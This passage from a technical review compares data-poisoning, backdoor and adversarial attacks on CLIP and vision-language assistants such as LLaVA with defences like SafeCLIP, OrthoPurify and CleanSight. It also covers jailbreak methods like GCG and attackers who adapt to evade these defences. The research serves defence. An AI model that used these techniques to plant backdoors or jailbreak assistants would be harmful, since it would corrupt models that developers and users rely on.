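Both methods compare one summary vector per photo with one per caption, which can miss details. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares the photo's patches with the caption's words instead. It pairs them using optimal transport, which FOA-Attack also uses to align two images. For each caption in a pool of 10,000, the program finds the pairing of patches and words with the smallest total distance between their vectors. It then gives the photo the caption with the smallest total.

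Zhang and colleagues tested all three defences at poison rates of 0.5% on the million pairs and 0.5% or 5% on COCO, which are higher than the rates in SafeCLIP's main tests. In the "blended" attack, the trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole photo.

| Training | Chosen photos, 1 million pairs | Chosen photos, COCO | Blended, 1 million pairs | Blended, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.8% | 68.8% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
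| RoCLIP | 56.3% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 43.6% |
| SafeCLIP | 6.3% | 25.0% | 5.5% | 36.7% |
| Optimal transport | 0% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

The new method also had the best average zero-shot accuracy over ten tests, at 13.1%, compared with 11.7% for SafeCLIP and 10.4% for ordinary CLIP. Its main drawback is the extra computation, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could limit its use on very large datasets.

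RoCLIP lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained on the vectors by an average of 8.3 points in the SafeCLIP tests, but raised it by about six points in the optimal-transport tests. The SafeCLIP tests gave RoCLIP 24 passes through the data and the other methods 48, because the poison takes effect again when RoCLIP training runs longer. The shorter training probably caused some of the loss in accuracy.

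An attacker who knows about these defences would try to make the false captions fit the photos better. ToxicTextCLIP uses better-fitting captions, and it succeeded on most of its chosen photos even with a defence in place. The partly true captions in BadCLIP++ should also be harder to detect. Yang and colleagues tested a different tactic, in which the attacker puts the trigger on photos of the target category and gives them correct captions. SafeCLIP classed 94.5% of those pairs as risky, and the attack failed.

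### Searching the data with a trained model

A defender who has the data can also train a model on it, look for suspicious examples in its vectors, delete them and train again. Li and colleagues noticed that photos with the trigger form a much denser cluster than clean ones. With 1% of the photos poisoned, a filter that removed dense clusters caught 96.6% of the poison and wrongly discarded 10.2% of the clean photos. After retraining, the attack worked 13.3% of the time. A stricter definition of a cluster reduced the share of clean photos discarded to 0.4% but missed a fifth of the poison, and the attack then worked 43.8% of the time.

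*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method for CLIP, which Huang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, relies on sparse neighbourhoods instead. Both findings may be right, because a small, tight group far from everything else looks dense if the program examines only the nearest few neighbours, and sparse if it looks for more neighbours than the group contains. Retraining a full-sized CLIP is expensive, so a defender would want to run the search on a smaller model first.

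### Repairing a CLIP model after training

Most developers download CLIP and never see its training data. CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires the weights and a set of clean image–caption pairs. It continues training with CLIP's usual loss plus two contrastive losses, one comparing images only with images and one comparing captions only with captions. These extra losses encourage the encoder to represent a photo by its own content, which weakens an arbitrary link between a patch and a caption.

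The pairs used with CleanCLIP have to be clean. Yang and colleagues report that using its losses on poisoned data can strengthen the attack, because the image loss groups the triggered photos together and CLIP's loss then associates the group with the false captions.

In the BadCLIP++ experiments, CleanCLIP removed most of an ordinary patch's effect but little of BadCLIP's. CleanCLIP's clean training pairs contain no triggered photos, so the training doesn't directly correct the model's response to the trigger. The backdoor weakens only if training on ordinary photos happens to disrupt it. That is less likely with BadCLIP because even an unpoisoned CLIP encodes its patch as similar to the target category.

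### Checking the weights for a backdoor

A defender who has only the model's weights can search for an input that behaves like a trigger. Wang and colleagues do this for CLIP's text encoder with a program called AMDET. The encoder's attention normally concentrates on a marker at the start of the prompt, but a trigger draws the attention to itself and makes the vectors for all the tokens similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. AMDET inserts an artificial token vector into ordinary prompts and adjusts the vector to see whether it can produce both effects.

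OpenAI's official CLIP contains vectors that act like backdoor triggers, although nobody planted them. The detection method AMDET is meant to distinguish these from real backdoors by how the loss changes around them. Its F1 score was 89.9% on 3,600 backdoored and clean models, so it still misclassifies a fair number. Checking a model takes about five minutes on a gaming graphics card.

This is useful for image search and image generators, but not for LLaVA, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. For image encoders, Wang and colleagues point to an earlier program, DECREE, which searches for a trigger in the image itself. BadVision's training makes that kind of search harder.

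### Removing the backdoor from the assistant's weights

OrthoPurify, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, requires the suspect weights, the original weights from before fine-tuning, and 64 clean examples. (This is a different Yang from the one behind RoCLIP and SafeCLIP.) For each weight matrix in the projector, it computes how much fine-tuning changed the matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{original}}$$

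It then finds the ten input directions along which the matrix changed most. For comparison, it trains the original projector on the clean examples for eight steps and finds the ten main directions of that change. Eight steps are far too few to teach the task, but the main directions settle after about two.

Most directions in the suspect change lie within 30 degrees of the clean ones. In all six attacks that Yang and colleagues tried, however, at least one was more than 70 degrees away. They call these directions hijacked, and OrthoPurify removes every direction beyond 50 degrees. If the columns of $D$ are those directions, the repaired matrix is

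$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{suspect}}-\Delta W\,D D^\top$$

The repaired matrix gives the same output as the original matrix for inputs that lie entirely along the removed directions, and the same output as the suspect matrix for inputs at right angles to all of them. Most of what the assistant learned in fine-tuning therefore survives.

The procedure takes under a minute and removed three to seven directions per attack on LLaVA. When the researchers instead removed the same number of directions at random, the attacks still worked 37% to 71% of the time on average.

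OrthoPurify also reduced BadVision's success rate from 96.9% to 6.8%, though a developer who has the original CLIP weights could use those instead. The method is more valuable when the fine-tuned part does something the developer wants to keep.

### Correcting attention while the assistant runs

CleanSight checks each image as the assistant processes it, without changing the model's weights. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) noticed that in the middle layers of the language model, image vectors normally get much less attention than the user's words. A trigger reverses this. The vectors for the patches that contain it draw attention away from the question, an effect the researchers call attention stealing.

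For each attention head $h$ in three middle layers $\ell$, CleanSight divides the attention going to the image by the attention going to the prompt:

$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha_j^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j\in\text{prompt}}\alpha_j^{\ell,h}}$$

It compares these ratios with those for about 200 clean examples. If they are further from the average than those of 99% of the clean examples, it blocks the image vectors that get unusually high attention in all later layers. The assistant can still describe the photo, probably because the earlier layers have already passed on much of the photo's ordinary content.

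Changing the pixels is much less effective. In tests on VQAv2, all six attacks still worked at least 98% of the time after the image was blurred. Deleting 90% of the image vectors at random barely helped either, so the defender has to find the right ones to delete.

### Results across attacks

The table shows success rates on COCO captions for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three columns of figures come from Yang and colleagues. The last comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained their own backdoored models with half the examples poisoned.

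| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Clean training | OrthoPurify | CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | noise patch | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | faint picture over the photo | 97.9% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 98.6% | 96.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| ISSBA | hidden pattern, different in each photo | 98.4% | 83.6% | 0% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | patch | 100% | 96.1% | 0% | 0% |
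| VLOOD | patch | 81.6% | 28.3% | 0% | 0.4% |

OrthoPurify had the same success on VQAv2 questions and on Qwen3-VL-8B. With CleanSight, at most 5% of attacks worked on three other datasets. CleanSight also worked at lower poison rates. When 30 of 3,000 examples were poisoned, the noise patch succeeded every time without CleanSight and never with it. When three were poisoned, the backdoor didn't form.

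Both defences usually preserve normal performance, but not always. On a model with the VLOOD backdoor, CleanSight lowered accuracy on clean OK-VQA questions from 66.5% to 53.3%, and OrthoPurify lowered it on VQAv2 from 70.2% to 61.4%. OrthoPurify also lowered an unpoisoned LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy by four points, so applying it to every downloaded model as a precaution can make clean models less accurate.

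When Yang and colleagues reran CleanSight on their own TrojVLM model, the attack still worked 11.7% of the time, and each answer took 50% longer. Three researchers worked on both CleanSight and Yang and colleagues' defence, so these results are not independent confirmation.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who controls training can train the model to avoid the sign that a defence looks for. Yang and colleagues trained a patch backdoor with a penalty on changes outside the clean directions. The attack still worked 91% to 96% of the time against OrthoPurify at its standard threshold of 50 degrees. At 30 degrees it worked up to 25% of the time, and at 20 degrees it never worked. A stronger penalty didn't help the attacker, because it destroyed the backdoor.

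The lower threshold reduced caption scores by up to 8.5 points. Since a defender can't know whether the attacker has prepared for OrthoPurify, it seems wiser to start at 20 degrees and raise the threshold only if normal performance suffers.

CleanSight held up better at its standard settings. Zhang and colleagues tested three penalties, each with three triggers. Two penalties kept the attention ratios close to normal, and the third spread attention evenly over the image. The highest remaining attack success rate was 7.4%. Neither team tested StripWake, whose backdoor appears only when the software compresses the image vectors.

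### Poison without a trigger

The defences for CLIP's training data can handle poison that has no trigger, because they look for captions that don't fit their images. This poison is much harder to find once the model is trained, because a tester would have to try the exact photo the attacker chose, and nothing about that photo looks unusual. According to Yang and colleagues, the published remedy for this case is to fine-tune CLIP on a clean dataset as large as the original, which few developers could do.

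Shadowcast poses a similar problem for assistants. An assistant it has poisoned talks about fuel when shown an ordinary photo of an engine light. The photo contains no patch that could divert attention, so CleanSight has no obvious sign to detect. OrthoPurify might remove the false link if learning it changed the weights in an unusual direction, but the change could also look like ordinary learning about dashboards. The tests of both defences used only attacks with triggers.

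Checking the fine-tuning data seems more promising. Shadowcast's altered photos match their captions to a human reviewer but not to the encoder, so comparing each photo with its caption using CLIP might reveal the mismatch. Yang and colleagues describe an existing filter for CLIP's fine-tuning data that drops pairs with low similarity. They warn that the right cut-off differs between attacks and that a strict one discards many clean examples. Such a filter would probably work better on Shadowcast's photos of Trump and Biden than on photos of two dashboard lights, which CLIP may barely distinguish.

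## How these threats compare with attacks on image-only and text-only models

LLaVA joins an image encoder, which can also work as a classifier, to a language model, which can also run without images. Few experiments directly test whether joining them made either one easier to attack, because researchers usually attack one kind of model and compare their results with someone else's figures for another.

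### Adjusting pixels and searching for words

An attacker who has a language model's weights can compute gradients for text, but can't follow them in small steps as with an image. Suppose $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for that vector. Replacing the token with one whose vector is $e'$ changes the loss by roughly

$$(e'-e_i)\cdot g_i$$

This estimate is accurate only for tiny changes, and the nearest other token is usually too far away. The attacker can use the estimate to list promising tokens, but must run the model on each one to see which works. With about 32,000 tokens to choose from at each of 30 positions, there are around $10^{135}$ possible texts.

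Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used both kinds of attack on harmless conversations to try to make the model reply with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. For the text attacks, they used two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, which could choose up to 30 tokens. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with those tokens placed before or after the user's question.

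| Language model | ARCA, before | GBDA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no safety training | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA, no safety training | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna, trained to avoid toxic output | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

The image attacks targeted LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA Adapter. Each attack started from an image of random noise and ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for up to 500 steps. The attacks succeeded every time on all four models.

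The text and image attacks weren't compared on equal terms. The text attacks had only 30 tokens, while the image attacks could alter a whole picture with no real limit on the size of the change, though the changes they made were very small. If the pictures were 224 × 224 pixels with colours on a scale from 0 to 1, the average change for LLaVA was about half a level out of 255. The text attacks also targeted Vicuna itself, whereas the image attacks targeted assistants built on language models like it, and the extra training may have weakened the assistants' resistance to toxic output. Running the text attacks on LLaVA would have separated the effect of the target model from that of the type of attack.

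Carlini and colleagues tested how well the text attacks worked. They searched by brute force for short texts that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare token, so they knew each test case had a solution. ARCA found a solution in only 11% of cases and GBDA in 3%. When the attacks could choose ten times as many tokens, ARCA succeeded in 31% of cases and GBDA in 10%. Vicuna's apparent resistance to text attacks was therefore weak evidence of safety, and the researchers conjectured that a better search would succeed.

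### What better text attacks changed

Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG, a better method of searching for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. Gupta and colleagues report that strings optimised on Vicuna also raised the measured harmfulness of answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2 by around 24%. So the conjecture was right, and the single-digit success rates on Vicuna no longer reflect how vulnerable text-only models are.

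Even after GCG, text may be harder to attack than images when the attacker has the weights. In the jailbreak tests on MiniGPT-4 described earlier, optimised text took about 12 times as much computation as an image and was less effective. However, those tests predate many text attacks, and a fair comparison would use the same model, requests and computing time for both.

Gupta and colleagues came closer to isolating what an image adds by attacking text-only language models. They put 80 adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, before each harmful request. Like image vectors, these didn't have to match any real token. The soft prompts could jailbreak the model they were made on, although results varied a lot between runs. They mostly failed on other models.

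A text-only language model has the same weakness, but it is harder to exploit because an outsider can normally send only tokens. Text still looks like the better choice for jailbreaking a commercial assistant whose weights are secret, because optimised strings have transferred well between some open assistants, while the best transferable jailbreak images barely affected GPT-5.

### The same altered images, with and without a language model

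An attacker uses the same PGD steps and budget against an image classifier as against a multimodal assistant, and only the loss differs. One of the more direct comparisons is in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023), which is also the source of the earlier claim that specific questions protect an assistant. The researchers altered images using only the encoder, then tested both the encoder and the assistants built on it.

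The encoder had to pick a correct caption for each photo from those in COCO. The assistant wrote its own caption, which a text encoder matched to the closest one in the same collection. The table shows how often the top match was correct before and after 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Encoder and assistant | Encoder, clean | Encoder, attacked | Assistant, clean | Assistant, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
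| CLIP, in LLaVA-1.5-13B | 57.7% | 10.4% | 36.6% | 13.1% |
| EVA-CLIP, in InstructBLIP | 64.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 1.9% |
| EVA-CLIP, in BLIP-2 | 64.1% | 1.1% | 32.3% | 1.4% |

Adding a language model gave InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 almost no protection. Under attack, LLaVA kept about a third of its normal score, while CLIP kept less than a fifth. However, the attack targeted CLIP's summary vector, and this approach damaged LLaVA much less than VEAttack did, so LLaVA's advantage may only reflect the target of the attack.

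### Robustness scores for classifiers and assistants

Classifiers and assistants both collapse under a strong attack without a defence, and both recover partway with adversarial training. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes APGD, to test CLIP encoders after adversarial training on ImageNet. With TeCoA, which trains on category captions, ImageNet accuracy was 63.3% on clean images and 32.8% under attack at 4/255. Two methods derived from TeCoA scored 30.1% and 31.1% under attack.

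LLaVA with a TeCoA encoder has nearly the same scores on VQAv2, at 63.2% on clean images and 31.7% at 4/255, but the similarity means little. A random guess is right 0.1% of the time on ImageNet, whereas more than a third of VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers, so some of LLaVA's 31.7% probably comes from guessing. TeCoA also trains on ImageNet, with the same 1,000 categories. On 16 other classification datasets, Waseda and colleagues measured an average of 43.3% on clean images and 21.8% under attack. The two groups also trained their encoders separately and used different attacks. LLaVA's caption scores can't be compared directly with any of these figures because CIDEr isn't a percentage.

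A deeper difference is that a classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, while an assistant writes its own. With 1,000 categories, each image has 999 wrong answers, and adversarial training can work directly on all of them. A 20-token answer from an assistant has about $10^{90}$ possibilities. Malik and colleagues point out that an attacker can aim for invented details or unsafe advice while the text stays fluent and plausible. An assistant could therefore do well on attacked VQAv2 questions and still be open to manipulation that the test doesn't measure.

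A robust classifier does not necessarily make a good encoder for an assistant. Malik and colleagues took several robust encoders and trained a single matrix $W$ for each, so that the converted vector $W\phi_r(x)$ pointed in nearly the same direction as CLIP's vector for the same image. They then used the converted vectors for zero-shot classification under a mild attack (1/255). Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did poorly on other datasets, while large encoders first trained on attacked images with captions did well. This quick test correctly suggested which encoders would protect LLaVA, while ImageNet scores alone might not have.

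Assistants that share an encoder are at greater risk than a classifier that a company trains itself, because nobody else has that classifier's weights. The difference isn't absolute, since many classifiers also start from public networks, but building an encoder from scratch costs far more than most assistant developers would want to spend.

### Altering the image and the text together

A model that takes two inputs can face an attack on both. Most research on this concerns matching models, such as CLIP and ALBEF, that search for the right picture for a caption or the right caption for a picture. The attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ and caption $t'$ that minimise

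$$\cos\big(f_I(x'),\,f_T(t')\big)$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text encoders. The image has to stay within the perturbation budget, and the attacker can replace only a set number of words.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, trace how these attacks developed. Sep-Attack altered the image and the text separately. Co-Attack added a loss that takes account of both, so that the two changes work together. The Set-Level Guidance Attack (SGA) then tried to make the results transfer to other models, using several captions per image and resized, noisy copies of the image. It has three stages, which most later attacks copied:

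1. Replace a word in the caption so that the caption matches the image less well.
2. Use PGD to move the image away from the new caption.
3. Return to the original caption and replace a word again, this time to move it away from the altered image.

Ren and colleagues found a fault in each stage. In the first, attackers chose the word whose removal most changed the caption's own vector, without looking at the image. Ren and colleagues instead choose the word that most affects how well the caption matches the image. The second stage pushes the image away from the caption, which often mentions things that aren't in the picture. If a photo shows a dog with a ball and the caption also mentions its owner, pushing the image away from "owner" wastes effort, so they first delete the least relevant words. They drop the third stage because it mostly fits the attack more tightly to the surrogate.

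On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photos, the simpler method transferred 8% to 15% better than the best earlier one and took about a third of the time. If an attacker knows a model's weights, being able to change both the image and the text can't weaken the attack, because the attacker can always leave one unchanged. On an unknown model, however, the extra optimisation can make the attack less effective.

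How much this matters for assistants depends on the attacker. A stranger who posts an image online can't edit the question a user will type. A user attempting a jailbreak controls both inputs, but existing evidence suggests that optimising them together transfers poorly to other models. UMK, the jailbreak that takes this approach, had a 70% success rate on its own surrogate model and about 5% on other models.

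### Harm that crosses between text and images

Attackers can also use one kind of input to a multimodal model to damage how it handles the other. Images can weaken refusals that a language model learned from text, as earlier sections describe, and can sometimes trigger a backdoor planted with text alone. Weakening refusals this way requires a model that both accepts images and has learned to refuse requests, which rules out image classifiers and text-only models.

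A false caption in the training data can cause CLIP to misread a photo, even if the photo is unchanged. Yao and colleagues argue that poisoning text is in some ways more effective than poisoning images, because websites often crop and compress images, which can destroy a trigger, but usually leave captions intact.

Their poisoned captions also read more smoothly than real ones. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 409 for the poisoned captions and 755 for the original web captions, which are often repetitive or ungrammatical. A filter that removed clumsy text would therefore discard many genuine captions before it caught the poisoned ones. Yao and colleagues suggest checking whether each thing a caption mentions is visible in the picture, which is impossible with a text-only dataset.

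### How much poison each kind of model needs

When Carlini and Terzis first poisoned CLIP, they compared their poison rates with those from earlier work on image models. The table also includes the text-model result described below, which is measured as a share of tokens.

| Model | Attacker's aim | Share of training data | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | misclassification | about 1% | images with correct labels |
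| Semi-supervised classifier | one chosen image | 0.1% | images without labels |
| CLIP | backdoor patch | 0.01% | images with false captions |
| CLIP | one chosen photo | 0.0001% | images with false captions |
| Language model, 13 billion parameters | nonsense after a trigger | 0.00016% | documents |

Poisoning rates for CLIP and for image-only classifiers are hard to compare directly because CLIP's attackers could write any caption they liked, while the others faced tighter restrictions. CLIP appears to need 100 times less poisoned data than a supervised classifier for an attacker to plant a backdoor, and 1,000 times less than a semi-supervised one for an attacker to change how the model classifies a single image. But the supervised attack was clean-label, meaning that every poisoned photo had to match its label so that a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. In semi-supervised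 learning, the model works out most of the labels itself, so the attacker can't supply false ones. A fair comparison would let the supervised attacker use false labels too.

Carlini and Terzis consider CLIP harder to poison than an image-only classifier in one respect, because training can fit a false image-caption pair by changing the text encoder instead of the image encoder. Much of the practical danger comes from how people collect the training data. ImageNet's makers paid people to label images, whereas no one checks by hand the web captions used to train CLIP.

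### Whether the number or the share matters

Larger datasets are harder to poison if an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, but easier if a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough, because there are more places to plant them. The best evidence on which is true comes from text-only models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens.

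Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to make the model write nonsense whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller, yet the attack was no weaker.

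Model size and dataset size rose together in that comparison, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden some dilution of the poison. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. Their fine-tuning experiments separate the two effects better because they used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, while varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The success of a backdoor that switched off refusals still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service produced the same pattern.

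These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the ones planted in pretraining would survive commercial models' safety training. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

The share does matter for other kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text. If $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

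$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

In a smooth, well-behaved model, the exponent $a$ would be 2. The poison would shift the weights in proportion to $\epsilon$, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, a small shift would raise the loss only in proportion to the square of the shift. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare, highly informative examples, which a model can't fully learn from without also giving the poison more influence.

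The two findings are compatible. A backdoor's trigger almost never occurs in clean data, so training on more clean text does little to remove the backdoor. General damage affects the model's predictions on ordinary text, which every clean example helps correct.

If that explanation is right, a backdoor in CLIP might need only a fixed number of pairs, because a checkerboard patch is as rare in web photos as a random trigger phrase is in text. An attack on one chosen photo of a shop front has to compete with every correctly captioned shop front in the dataset, and a larger dataset has more of them. This is speculation, and the experiments on CLIP don't settle it, since the one that varied the dataset size stopped at 3 million pairs.

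The kind of training data also matters, even when the number and share of poisoned pairs are the same. Yao and colleagues planted the same poison in two sets of 1 million image-caption pairs. A one-word trigger made the attacker's chosen kind of picture the top result in 93% of searches with a model trained on Conceptual Captions, but in 71% with one trained on the noisier YFCC.

There is even less evidence for assistants. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that image triggers that did poorly in LLaVA-1.5 with 1% of the examples poisoned all worked reliably at about 5%. Raising the percentage normally raises the number of poisoned examples too, so the result can't show which of the two mattered. A test like the one on Llama would keep the number of poisoned examples at, say, Shadowcast's 50 while increasing the clean examples from 3,500 to 350,000. None of the studies of poisoned assistants described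 here included such a test.

### How language can help the defender

Captions are useful for defence as well as attack, and Waseda and colleagues used them to improve adversarial training. They first measured how different training attacks affect an image's similarity to text in CLIP. Clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 with their category labels and 0.313 with full captions. TeCoA's attack cut the first to 0.120 but the second only to 0.203, so CLIP could still recognise much of what the captions described. Training on such images therefore gives an encoder little exposure to attacks on the parts of the scene that the label leaves out.

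QT-AFT uses another model to write a detailed caption for each training photo, then alters the photo to reduce its match with both the caption and the photo's original vector. This lowered the cosine with the caption to 0.091. After training on these harder images, the encoder had the best average accuracy under attack over 16 datasets it hadn't trained on, and the highest score on 12 of them. Its average accuracy on clean images was 51.6%, compared with 43.3% for TeCoA and 50.3% for FARE. Captions that described objects' properties as well as naming them helped further, and an ordinary classifier's labels don't include such descriptions. The tests covered only classification, so they don't show how much QT-AFT would protect LLaVA.

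Language can also make the attacker's job harder to define, because fooling an assistant requires guessing what the user will ask, whereas fooling a classifier only requires changing the label. In one example from Cui and colleagues, the attack altered a photo of two sheep so that it matched the caption "a photo of a sheep" less closely. LLaVA then answered questions about the sheep incorrectly but still answered questions about other parts of the scene correctly.

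The most striking results are on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, where the attacks reduced the encoders' accuracy by 99.73% and the assistants' by only 8.10%. These figures measure different tasks. The encoder had to match each picture with a caption, which the attack directly targeted, while the assistant had to answer a question that often came with helpful written context. If an assistant can answer from the text alone, ruining the picture won't hurt its accuracy. Testing it without pictures would show how much the small drop reflects real resistance to the attack.

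Cui and colleagues also deliberately gave the assistant more context through query decomposition, which adds questions about whether particular objects are present before asking the assistant to classify the image. This made the attacks less effective, but the attacker had prepared the images using only the encoder, without planning for the extra questions. An attacker who knew about them in advance could probably overcome this protection, as in the earlier tests with known questions.
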